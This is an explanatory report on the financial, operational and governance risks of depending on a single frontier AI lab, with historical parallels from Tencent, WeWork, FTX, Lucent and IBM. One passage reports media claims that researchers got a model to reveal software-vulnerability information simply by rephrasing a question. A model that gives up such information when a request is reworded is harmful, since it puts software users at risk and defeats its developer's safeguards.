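# Betting on one AI developer: what large investments in frontier labs show about concentration, dependence and safety

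## The ways investors and companies become tied to one AI developer

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known independent labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Since 2019, other businesses have made much of their financial success depend on one of these labs. Some bought shares in a lab, while others built data centres for it, resold its models or designed products around them.

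These ties affect more than the companies that sign the contracts. When a lab runs short of money or withdraws a model, everyone who relies on that lab or model is affected. Companies that fund a lab's growth may also gain some influence over how carefully it develops the technology.

### What a lab sells and what it has to pay for

Labs mainly sell access to their models. A business customer sends text, images or code to the model and pays by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of a word. These usage fees brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and subscriptions brought in a smaller part, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI also earns money from ads, which it began showing in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that by August the company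 expected ads to bring in $1 billion a year.

A lab's main cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power it needs to train and run its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that training a model cost close to $1 billion and would soon cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The cost of running a finished model grows with sales, because every answer uses chips and electricity. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and spent $34.5 billion, more than half of it on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI loses far more. Landymore gives its third-quarter operating loss as $10.9 billion, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion. People familiar with OpenAI's finances told The Information that it is on track to use up $45 billion in cash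 in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

Labs also have to reserve computing capacity years ahead, through contracts called compute commitments that oblige them to pay for it over several years. By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion of these commitments, with $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. OpenAI told investors in February to expect about $600 billion of compute spending, then gave a figure of $856 billion in its July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

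Anthropic raised more money while most of its earlier funding was unspent, mostly to back payments that have not yet fallen due. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. A month later, it raised about $91.6 billion more by selling shares to the public and a further $26 billion from chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026).

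### Four ties

**Owning shares** gives an investor a claim on the lab's future profits and sometimes a vote. The Japanese group SoftBank, for example, has paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* Some investors begin with convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at an agreed price.

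**Selling compute.** SpaceX rents Anthropic more than 220,000 AI chips for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029. Such a supplier gains a customer big enough to justify a whole data centre, but has to find another use for it if the customer leaves. Anthropic is exposed too, because either side can end the contract at 90 days' notice and SpaceX's own AI division, xAI, is a direct competitor. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

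**Distributing models.** Google offers Claude to its cloud customers through its Vertex AI platform and keeps a fee. It also sells its own Gemini models to many of the same customers. Distribution through cloud companies helps a lab reach more buyers, and cloud marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But these partnerships can also limit the lab's freedom. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study of the largest such partnerships, describes at least one contract that in effect stopped the lab from releasing a new model itself before its cloud partner had it.

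**Building on models.** A customer that builds on a model fits its instructions, tests and working habits to the way that model behaves. If it cannot quickly do the work another way, it has what this report calls single-provider dependence. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, depended on Anthropic in this way until the two clashed over military uses of Claude. Even though the department badly wanted to leave, it needed months to move most of its work. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in June 2026, about three months after cutting ties, the department announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models and "will no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

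### Amazon and Anthropic

One company can have all four ties to an AI developer at once. Anthropic's prospectus, published for investors before its public share sale, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon is the most complete example.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. It invested $8 billion through convertible notes by the end of 2025 and $10 billion through preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to Amazon's accounts as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at the offer price (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). This stake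 excludes notes that Amazon has yet to convert.

Amazon also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, which must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. When it announced the deal, Anthropic said it runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and that over 100,000 customers reach Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for models. Amazon also has its own Nova models, which compete with Claude.

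Some of the money invested in an AI developer returns to the investor as revenue. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Amazon for compute. Amazon records those payments as cloud revenue, and it also records a gain on its stake whenever Anthropic's valuation rises. This is a form of vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in a customer that uses the money to buy from that supplier. FTC staff called it "circular spending" and thought it might help cloud companies limit their possible losses. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that if its lab defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. That reasoning holds as long as other buyers want the capacity, which is less likely if the lab fails because demand for AI has fallen everywhere.

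Two months before its Anthropic deal, Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI and signed a $100 billion cloud contract with it, GeekWire reports. Having deals with both labs protects Amazon if one overtakes the other, but gives it little protection if spending on AI as a whole falls.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of a portfolio, revenue stream or set of operations that rests on one company. For a portfolio, finance has a standard way to work out what concentration does to risk, which goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz in the 1950s. With two holdings, the formula is:

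σp² = w²σ1² + (1−w)²σ2² + 2w(1−w)ρσ1σ2

Here w is the fraction of the portfolio invested in the lab. The lab's volatility, σ1, is how widely its yearly returns vary around their average. The rest of the portfolio has volatility σ2, and the whole portfolio has volatility σp. The correlation, ρ, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the lab's returns move with those of the rest of the portfolio.

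Suppose the lab stake has a volatility of 80%, the rest of the portfolio has a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. These inputs are illustrative. Anthropic's shares have traded for barely two weeks and OpenAI's do not trade on an exchange, so there is no long price record to estimate them from.

| | 5% in the lab | 30% in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stake alone, w²σ1² | 0.0016 | 0.0576 |
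| Rest of the portfolio, (1−w)²σ2² | 0.0361 | 0.0196 |
| Joint movement, 2w(1−w)ρσ1σ2 | 0.0076 | 0.0336 |
| Total variance, σp² | 0.0453 | 0.1108 |
| Portfolio volatility, σp | about 21% | about 33% |

The small stake barely changes the portfolio's volatility, which would have been 20% without it. When the stake is 30% of the portfolio, the lab's own variance term makes up more than half of the total variance, and the investor's results depend mostly on one company.

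Portfolio risk also depends on how closely the holdings move together. With the same 30% stake, portfolio volatility is about 28% if the two holdings move independently and about 37% if their correlation is 0.9. An investor who owns a lab alongside chip makers and data-centre builders should therefore expect less protection from the rest of the portfolio than the number of holdings suggests. The same applies to a company like Amazon, whose ordinary business earns money from the lab it part-owns.

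### Losing money, losing service, losing influence

The formula covers only returns. People who talk about the risk of relying on a lab often conflate losing money, losing service, and losing influence over how the lab behaves. Each of these losses can happen without the others, and one party's loss is sometimes another's gain. For example, customers save money at shareholders' expense when a lab lowers its prices. Price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

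Customers can lose service from an AI developer even while its investors profit. In June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Customers who had built on those models lost access overnight, regardless of what they had paid. They needed a second source, meaning another supplier with an equivalent product, ready that day. Investors who held their shares could still have done well, since Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion at the time and went public five months later at about $1.5 trillion.

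Large investors do not necessarily have much influence either. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that belongs to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. An investor worried that the lab is moving too fast or too slowly cannot change its course by voting.

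Companies can also influence a lab in other ways. FTC staff found that some partnerships gave cloud companies a right to be consulted or to hear of important decisions in advance. A supplier can also favour other customers when capacity is short, a risk Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus. The June shutdown may be a more unusual example. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took the finding to the White House before the government acted. If those reports are right, Amazon, a shareholder without a vote, helped take the lab's main product off the market, at some risk to its own investment.

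### The case for a large bet, and the case against

Investors who favour large positions expect a few companies to capture most of the returns from AI, so they think a fund that spreads its money thinly will own many failures and too little of the winner. Amazon's early investment in Anthropic is the kind of result they have in mind. The notes it bought in 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the $83 offer price, the shares are worth roughly 40 or 16 times their conversion price. But one success chosen with hindsight is weak evidence of the odds. Uneven returns are also a reason to spread money around, because an investor who cannot tell which lab will win has to own several to be sure of owning that one.

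There is firmer evidence for the argument that large commitments get buyers better terms. Compute is scarce, and sellers reward buyers who commit early and on a large scale. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which, according to its amended prospectus, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the company named this spending and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation scheme as main reasons it went from a $974 million operating profit to a loss. FTC staff also found that some labs received discounts from their cloud partners well above certain advertised ones, although the staff could not compare them with what other large customers negotiate in private. Small contracts spread across many suppliers would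 probably not have secured the same prices or the same priority for capacity.

The basic argument against this is that investors can remove much of the risk peculiar to one company by diversifying, so they should not expect a reward for bearing it. Companies that supply a lab or build on its models face the added problem that they cannot exit quickly. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and a product built around one model takes time to move to another.

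Large commitments also bind the lab more tightly than they bind its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes its suppliers fixed sums even if sales slow, while its own customers can leave at any time. According to a PitchBook analyst, PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if spending on AI resources passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up.

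## Earlier concentrated bets in technology, 1981 to 2024

Companies made large bets on single technology firms long before frontier labs existed. Many of those bets have ended, so we know roughly what each cost, what it returned and why it turned out as it did.

### Naspers and Tencent, SoftBank and Alibaba

In 2001 the South African media group Naspers paid about $32 million for 46.5% of Tencent, a young Chinese company with a popular messaging service and very little revenue. Naspers kept all its shares until 2018, when it sold 2% of Tencent for $9.8 billion. In 2021 its subsidiary Prosus sold another 2% for $14.7 billion. The two sales brought in about 766 times the original investment, and the group still owned almost 29% of Tencent.

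SoftBank's stake in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba did nearly as well. SoftBank invested $20 million in 2000 and added more in the following years. At the end of Alibaba's first day of trading in New York, in September 2014, SoftBank's holding of about 32% was worth roughly $75 billion.

Naspers's investment in Tencent and SoftBank's investment in Alibaba both began as small bets. Naspers had a profitable pay-television business and could have lost the whole $32 million without much harm. SoftBank had bought into several hundred internet companies by 2000, and Alibaba was one of the smaller purchases. Tencent and Alibaba came to dominate their investors' portfolios because they grew while most other holdings did not. The two cases are therefore good evidence for keeping an investment that has done well, but much weaker evidence on whether to put a large share of a portfolio into one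 company at the start.

Keeping a winner was also harder than it looks in hindsight. SoftBank's own shares lost more than 95% of their value when the internet bubble burst, but its founder, Masayoshi Son, held on to Alibaba. Two decades later the Chinese government tightened its control of technology companies, and Alibaba's shares fell by more than three quarters in the two years to October 2022. SoftBank sold much of its stake in 2022 and recorded a gain of about $34 billion, but it would have made far more by selling in 2020.

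Frontier labs face the same political risk. The US order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 showed that a government can damage a lab's business overnight. But the entry price is now much higher. For SoftBank's 13% of OpenAI to return 766 times the $64.6 billion it cost, OpenAI would have to be worth about $380 trillion, more than three times the world's annual output. Investors in a lab can still make a great deal of money at today's prices, but they can no longer make a small bet that would cover the losses from hundreds of failed ones.

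### SoftBank and WeWork

WeWork rented office buildings on long leases, refitted them and let the space to companies and freelancers for short periods. SoftBank and its Vision Fund began investing in 2017, and in January 2019 SoftBank invested more at a valuation of $47 billion. That September WeWork abandoned its plan to sell shares to the public, after investors objected to its losses and to the power of its founder, Adam Neumann. SoftBank had already put more than $10 billion into the company. In October it agreed to a rescue worth up to $9.5 billion, at a valuation of about $8 billion.

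WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. SoftBank lost more than $14 billion on the company in total, according to 赵's June 2026 article on a Chinese financial news site, *单日大跌超10%，软银重押OpenAI的代价开始显现？*. 赵 blames WeWork's business model and governance, followed by the pandemic, which emptied its offices.

The rescue shows how an investor can add to a large stake even after beginning to doubt it. By October 2019 SoftBank had so much money in WeWork that letting it fail would have meant writing off everything, while lending more gave it a chance to recover some of the money. An investor with a small stake could have walked away at little cost. SoftBank could not, and this caused most of its extra loss. Any company that owned a large part of a struggling lab would face the same pressure, and the pressure would be stronger if the company also supplied the lab or resold its models.

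WeWork also owed far more than its customers had committed to pay it. Its 2019 prospectus listed about $47 billion of future lease payments, against about $4 billion of committed customer revenue. Anthropic's compute commitments create the same mismatch. But WeWork's losses in 2018 were about as large as its revenue, whereas Anthropic came close to covering its costs in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI, which lost more than $10 billion in a single quarter, looks more exposed than Anthropic in its current finances.

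A lab in trouble could try to sublet its computing capacity, much as WeWork tried to get out of leases. But chips lose value faster than office buildings, and other labs would probably be trying to sublet capacity at the same time.

### FTX and Anthropic

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX made a far better choice in Anthropic than SoftBank did in WeWork, but it missed most of the gain. In April 2022 FTX and its affiliates put $500 million into Anthropic, which was then a year old and had no product on sale. FTX collapsed that November, after customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that the company had spent much of the money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud.

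The Anthropic stake passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to turn FTX's remaining assets into cash for creditors. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two thirds of the shares for $884 million, and it sold the rest within a few months for $452 million. The total of about $1.34 billion was 2.7 times what FTX had paid two years earlier, and it helped the estate repay customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy.

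Most of Anthropic's rise in value came afterwards. If the estate's shares had risen about 16-fold by November 2026, as Amazon's 2024 notes did, they would have been worth about $21 billion. This estimate is rough because the estate and Amazon bought and sold on different terms, but even a considerable error would not close the gap between it and what the estate received.

The estate's managers had good reasons to sell. The creditors had already waited more than a year for their money, and holding the shares would have put it at risk again. The managers could not know what Anthropic would be worth in 2026.

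An investor therefore has to pick a company that will succeed, and pay for the stake with money that nobody can demand back before the company succeeds. FTX's customers could ask for their deposits on any day, so its stake was safe only while they trusted FTX. Amazon paid for its stake from the profits of an enormous business, so it could wait.

FTX committed fraud, but an honest investor can also be forced to sell. A fund may have to sell when its clients ask for their money back, and a company that borrows against shares it owns may have to sell when their price drops. SoftBank faces the second risk because it borrowed to buy OpenAI shares.

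### How often one company pays off

People remember Tencent and WeWork because investors made a fortune on the first and lost one on the second. Thousands of other investments had less dramatic results, and many of those companies no longer exist. Judging concentrated investing by the companies that lasted makes it look safer than it is, an error called survivorship bias.

Bessembinder (2018), in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, avoided this by including stocks that were later delisted. He studied all 25,967 common stocks in a database covering the main US exchanges from July 1926 to December 2016. For each, he calculated what an investor would have earned by buying at the first recorded price, reinvesting the dividends, and holding until the stock left the exchange or the study ended. When an exchange removed a stock, he counted the investor's final loss. He then compared each result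 with the return on one-month Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government that are among the safest investments available.

Only 42.6% of the stocks beat Treasury bills. The median stock lost 2.29% over its lifetime, and the most common result, rounded to the nearest 5%, was a loss of everything. The average lifetime return was nonetheless more than 18,000%, because a few stocks did so extraordinarily well. Sorting the stocks by what became of them shows how much survivorship bias would have distorted the picture:

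| What had happened to the stock by the end of 2016 | Number of stocks | Share that beat Treasury bills | Median lifetime return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still trading | 4,138 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Merged, exchanged or liquidated | 12,560 | 63.0% | 103% |
| Removed by the exchange | 9,187 | 6.8% | −92.0% |

Exchanges had delisted more than a third of all the stocks by 2016, and nearly all of those did badly. So someone who studied only the stocks still trading that year would have concluded that a typical stock beats Treasury bills.

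Bessembinder also calculated that the companies created nearly $35 trillion of wealth for shareholders beyond what Treasury bills would have earned. Five companies accounted for 10% of it and 90 companies for more than half. The top 1,092, about 4% of the companies, accounted for all of the net gain, and the other 96% together only matched Treasury bills.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a stock has an equal chance of rising or falling by 20% each year, so its average return is zero. After two years, it has a one-in-four chance of being up 44%, a one-in-two chance of being down 4%, and a one-in-four chance of being down 36%. The average return is still zero, but the investor loses money in three cases out of four. Compounding widens the range of gains and narrows the range of losses, since an investor can't lose more than 100%.

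The effect is stronger for riskier stocks. Let r be the natural logarithm of one plus the stock's return above Treasury bills, and suppose that r follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then:

mean return = exp(μ + σ²/2) − 1

median return = exp(μ) − 1

The mean is always higher than the median, and the gap widens as σ grows. With a σ of 80% a year, close to the volatility assumed for a lab stake in the earlier portfolio example, the mean return would have to exceed 38% a year for the median result to beat Treasury bills. A lab's shares can therefore be a good bet on average and still be more likely than not to do worse than a savings account.

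Bessembinder simulated an investor who held one randomly picked stock each month for the full 90 years. The investor did worse than the market in 96% of the simulations and worse than Treasury bills in 73%.

Gains have since become even more concentrated. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, extended the data to the end of 2025 and found that 46 companies accounted for half of $91 trillion in net wealth creation. Only 13 companies accounted for half of the net wealth created between 2017 and 2025, and the chip maker Nvidia alone contributed more than 9%. The pattern also appears worldwide. In a study of more than 64,000 stocks from 1991 to 2020, described in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, 2.4% of companies accounted for all of the net gain.

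These results give some support to investors who expect a handful of AI companies to earn most of the returns. Bessembinder allows that concentration can make sense for investors who particularly value a small chance of an enormous gain, or who can identify the winners in advance, but he does not show that many people can identify them.

His figures also cannot give the odds for a particular lab. Most of the stocks in his data belonged to companies much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and small companies fail more often. But the study begins when a company's shares start trading publicly, and much of the gain on Tencent, Alibaba and Anthropic went to people who had bought earlier. Anyone buying Anthropic's shares now is making a different bet from Amazon's in 2023.

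### Lucent and Nortel: lending to customers

Suppliers can become just as dependent on another company's success without meaning to invest in it. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent large sums to the new phone and internet companies that bought their products. Peterson's *Vendor finance* describes industrial companies as some of the most reckless lenders of the boom. Two of the largest were Lucent Technologies, formerly part of AT&T, and its Canadian rival Nortel.

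The accounting made this kind of lending attractive. Suppose equipment costs $60 to make and sells for $100, which was roughly Lucent's margin in 2000. The supplier lends the customer $100 to buy it, then reports $100 of revenue and $40 of profit, although no outside money has come in. If the customer repays the loan, the profit is real. If the customer goes bankrupt and the supplier recovers only $30, the supplier has to write off the other $70, which turns the reported $40 profit into a $30 loss.

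Lucent's dealings with Winstar Communications, which was building a wireless broadband network, followed this course on a large scale. *In re Winstar Communications*, a US appeals court opinion (Sloviter, 2009), describes how Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line in October 1998 to build the network, with nearly all of Winstar's assets as security.

In return, Winstar had to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge. The arrangement seemed to work at first. In May 2000 Winstar repaid about $1.2 billion with money from banks and other investors. Lucent wanted to keep a good customer, so it immediately opened a second $2 billion credit line, of which Winstar could borrow up to $1 billion at a time, and accepted much weaker security than before.

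The bankruptcy court found that Lucent pushed Winstar into buying equipment long before it was needed, and sometimes equipment it never needed. Some of it stayed in Lucent's warehouses. Many of these deals came at the end of a quarter, when Lucent was about to report its sales. The court concluded that Lucent had used Winstar "to inflate Lucent's own revenues", though it found Winstar's conduct at times just as questionable. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later brought a $1.1 billion accounting fraud case against Lucent, which Lucent settled. The complaint alleged that staff had hidden side agreements and that Lucent had improperly recorded a $125 million software sale to Winstar at the end of its 2000 financial year.

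Treasury & Risk (2002) reports that Lucent ignored internal warnings about its customers' ability to pay because sales staff wanted to keep revenue growing at the double-digit rates that Wall Street liked. In the last three months of 2000, Lucent used up $2.2 billion in cash.

In December 2000 Winstar borrowed $200 million from Siemens, another equipment maker. Lucent threatened to stop lending unless Winstar handed over the proceeds, and Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million. Early in 2001 Lucent refused to pay about $62 million that it owed a Winstar subsidiary for construction work. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April. One.Tel, an Australian phone company that Lucent had also financed, failed about six weeks later.

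Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 financial year, including about $1.3 billion for three projects, Winstar and One.Tel among them. By September 2001, customers had drawn $3.0 billion of Lucent's loans and guarantees, and Lucent expected to lose about 70% of that amount. An appeals court ordered Lucent to return $188.2 million to Winstar's bankruptcy trustee, Courthouse News reports.

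Nortel's loans to customers went bad at the same time. Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2001 reports $5.2 billion in customer loans and lending commitments at the end of 2000 and $2.1 billion a year later. The company had withdrawn some commitments because customers no longer met the conditions. It had also set aside $887 million for losses, about two thirds of what customers had borrowed. One customer, NETtel Communications, received $150 million in credit from Nortel in 2000 and went bankrupt that October. By December the highest bid for all its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

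Suppliers made these loans partly because of competition, not only out of greed. Customers often refused to consider a supplier that did not offer finance, so refusing to lend could mean losing the sale to a competitor. Nortel blamed the competition of 1999 and 2000 for the size of its loans. Suppliers had also planned to pass many of the loans on to banks and other lenders, and for a while they could. In 2001 those lenders pulled back just as the customers began to fail, so Nortel had to keep loans it had expected to sell. This was a correlated failure, in which several things go wrong together because they share a cause.

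The bad loans were only part of the damage. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans across 2001 and 2002. Over the same two years, its annual revenue fell from $28.9 billion to $12.3 billion, mostly because phone companies stopped buying, but also because it sold some businesses. By 2006, when it became part of its French rival Alcatel, Lucent had 29,800 employees, down from 153,000 in 1999 (Lazonick and March, *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*).

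The chip and cloud companies that now invest in AI labs face a similar problem. If a lab fails, they may lose their investment, but losing its orders could cost them more because they would have built factories and data centres to supply it.

Unlike Winstar's supplier, chip and cloud companies have mostly bought shares in labs instead of lending to them. A lab cannot default on shares, so a fall in its value does not by itself push it into bankruptcy. The labs also have far more revenue than Winstar ever did. A cloud company can rent spare chips to other customers, while much of Winstar's equipment had no other obvious buyer.

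In a US bankruptcy, the trustee can normally recover certain payments that the company made to creditors in the last 90 days, or in the last year if the creditor was an "insider". Lucent received its $188.2 million more than four months before Winstar's bankruptcy, but had to give it back because the courts decided that Lucent was an insider. Its influence came from its loans and supply contracts. Owning only non-voting shares might therefore not protect a cloud company that used its contracts to control a failing lab.

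### IBM and its two suppliers

IBM's first personal computer, launched in August 1981, is the best-known case of a customer building on other companies' technology. IBM usually made its own parts, but it wanted to get this machine to market in about a year, so it chose Intel's 8088 processor and an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company that mainly sold programming languages.

IBM insisted on a second source for the processor so that a factory fire or a price increase at Intel would not stop it from making computers. Intel agreed to let Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) make the same chip, and the two companies signed a broad technology agreement in 1982. Because AMD worked from Intel's design, IBM could put either company's chip in the same computer and run the same programs. IBM also bought 12% of Intel for $250 million around the end of 1982, when Intel needed money. It later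 raised its stake to about 20%, then sold it by 1987, before most of Intel's rise.

IBM had no such protection for the operating system, because Microsoft kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. IBM also offered buyers Digital Research's CP/M-86, but it cost $240 and Microsoft's system cost $40. Most buyers took the cheaper one, and software companies wrote programs for it. Within a few years those programs mattered more than the computer. Compaq and others built machines that ran them, bought the operating system from Microsoft and the chips from Intel, and took much of IBM's market. IBM tried to replace Microsoft's system with its own OS/2 and failed. It sold its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005 for about $1.75 billion.

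IBM's bet succeeded commercially for several years, and IBM might never have sold so many computers if it had made every part itself. Its mistake was to protect the supply of one part while another company gained control of the part customers could not easily replace.

Even the second source for chips did not last. In 1985 Intel introduced a much faster processor, the 386, and refused to share the design with AMD. By then too many programs had been written for Intel's chips for computer makers to switch. AMD took Intel to arbitration and eventually produced its own version, but Intel was the only supplier for about five years.

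A company that builds its product on one lab's models is in some ways better off than IBM was. People give instructions to AI models in ordinary language, so most will at least run on a competitor's model, whereas programs written for Microsoft's system did not run on CP/M-86. But two AI models will not behave identically the way Intel's and AMD's versions of the 8088 did. A customer that switches has to test its product again and may find that some of it works less well.

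### Why a seller might invite a competitor

Intel agreed to help AMD compete with it largely because of IBM's size. Economists have also shown that a seller can gain from having a competitor.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) starts from the cost of adopting a new product. Suppose a product is worth $100 to a customer, who must spend $30 on training and equipment before using it. Once the customer has spent the $30, the seller can charge up to $100. At that price, the customer ends up $30 worse off than if it had not bought the product. A sensible customer expects this and refuses to buy. The seller can promise to keep the price below $70, but it will have an incentive to break that promise later.

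The seller can make the promise believable by licensing another company to make the product. If competition will keep the price at $60, the customer gains $10 and buys. The seller has to share the market, but otherwise the customer would not buy at all. Farrell and Gallini find that licensing a competitor is profitable when the customer's set-up costs are large. When they are small, the seller can usually do just as well without committing itself, for example by offering a low price at the start.

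Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, makes a related argument about quality. A contract can fix a price, but it is much harder to specify quality, such as fast delivery or help when something breaks, so a lone supplier can let it slip once its customers depend on it. If the seller licenses a second producer, the two have to compete on quality, and buyers who know this will order more. Shepard shows that the original seller can earn more this way even if having two producers raises the industry's costs.

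Both arguments hold only if the seller cannot later remove the competitor. Intel's second source reassured buyers while they were deciding whether to adopt its chips, but Intel ended the arrangement with the next generation, when buyers had little choice left. A customer that relies on a second source therefore needs to know whether the arrangement covers future versions.

AI labs ask their customers for a similar kind of trust. A business that spends months building on a model cannot be sure what the next version will cost, how well it will do the same work, or whether the lab will keep offering the current one. Access to Claude through both Amazon and Google helps if one cloud service breaks down, but not if Anthropic raises its prices or has to withdraw the model, because both companies sell the same Anthropic product.

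To offer what Intel offered in 1982, a lab would have to let another company run its model independently. Developers of open-weight models do this by publishing the model's parameters, which anyone can then download and run without further permission. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameters of their most capable models. Doing so would make those models harder to charge for and harder to protect from misuse. The closest either lab has come to Intel's offer is the licence to OpenAI's technology that Microsoft obtained as an early investor.

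## Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft got its licence by paying for much of OpenAI's early growth. It first invested in July 2019, when OpenAI was a research group with almost no revenue, and by January 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. The contracts gave Microsoft wide commercial rights but almost no formal say in running the lab. That arrangement was severely strained in November 2023, and the two companies have been loosening their ties since.

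### What Microsoft paid for

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated aim is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, up to 100 times for the earliest ones. Any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

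The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, later examined the contracts. According to its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The three investments total $13 billion, so the second must have been about $2 billion.

In return, OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for its research and products, and buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft built for it. Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which it could put into its own software. At first only Microsoft could sell the products of the partnership, but from 2021 OpenAI could sell them too. Each company also paid the other a share of some of its revenue.

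Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. The board, which had no duty to Microsoft's shareholders, could therefore in principle cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology OpenAI might produce. The Information later reported that the companies had also agreed that a system would count as AGI only if it could earn about $100 billion in profit.

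The profit OpenAI could allocate to Microsoft was also capped, at a reported $92 billion according to FTC staff. That is about seven times the $13 billion investment, which would be an excellent return but far below what Naspers made on Tencent.

Microsoft had few formal powers over OpenAI. The 2019 and 2021 contracts let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 contract dropped the right. Its voting rights in the subsidiary covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. Microsoft also had an informal link to OpenAI through the investor Reid Hoffman, who sat on both boards for more than three years until he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

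### How the investment came back as cloud revenue

Semafor reported in November 2023 that much of the $10 billion would reach OpenAI in instalments, and as Azure credits instead of cash. Microsoft's later filings are consistent with slow payment. By the end of 2025, almost three years after the last of the three deals, it had provided $11.7 billion of the $13 billion, according to Game Industry Library (2026).

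Suppose Microsoft invests $10 billion and OpenAI spends $8 billion of it on Azure, which costs Microsoft $5 billion to provide. Microsoft reports $8 billion of revenue and $3 billion of gross profit, much as Lucent did on equipment that its own loans paid for. Its real outlay is $7 billion, made up of the $5 billion cost of the service and the $2 billion that OpenAI spent elsewhere. In return it gets a stake nominally priced at $10 billion. A pension fund would pay the full $10 billion for the same stake, so a cloud company can afford to offer a lab more generous terms.

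At least one of the cloud companies in the FTC study had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions, but internal documents from more than one company linked the two. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

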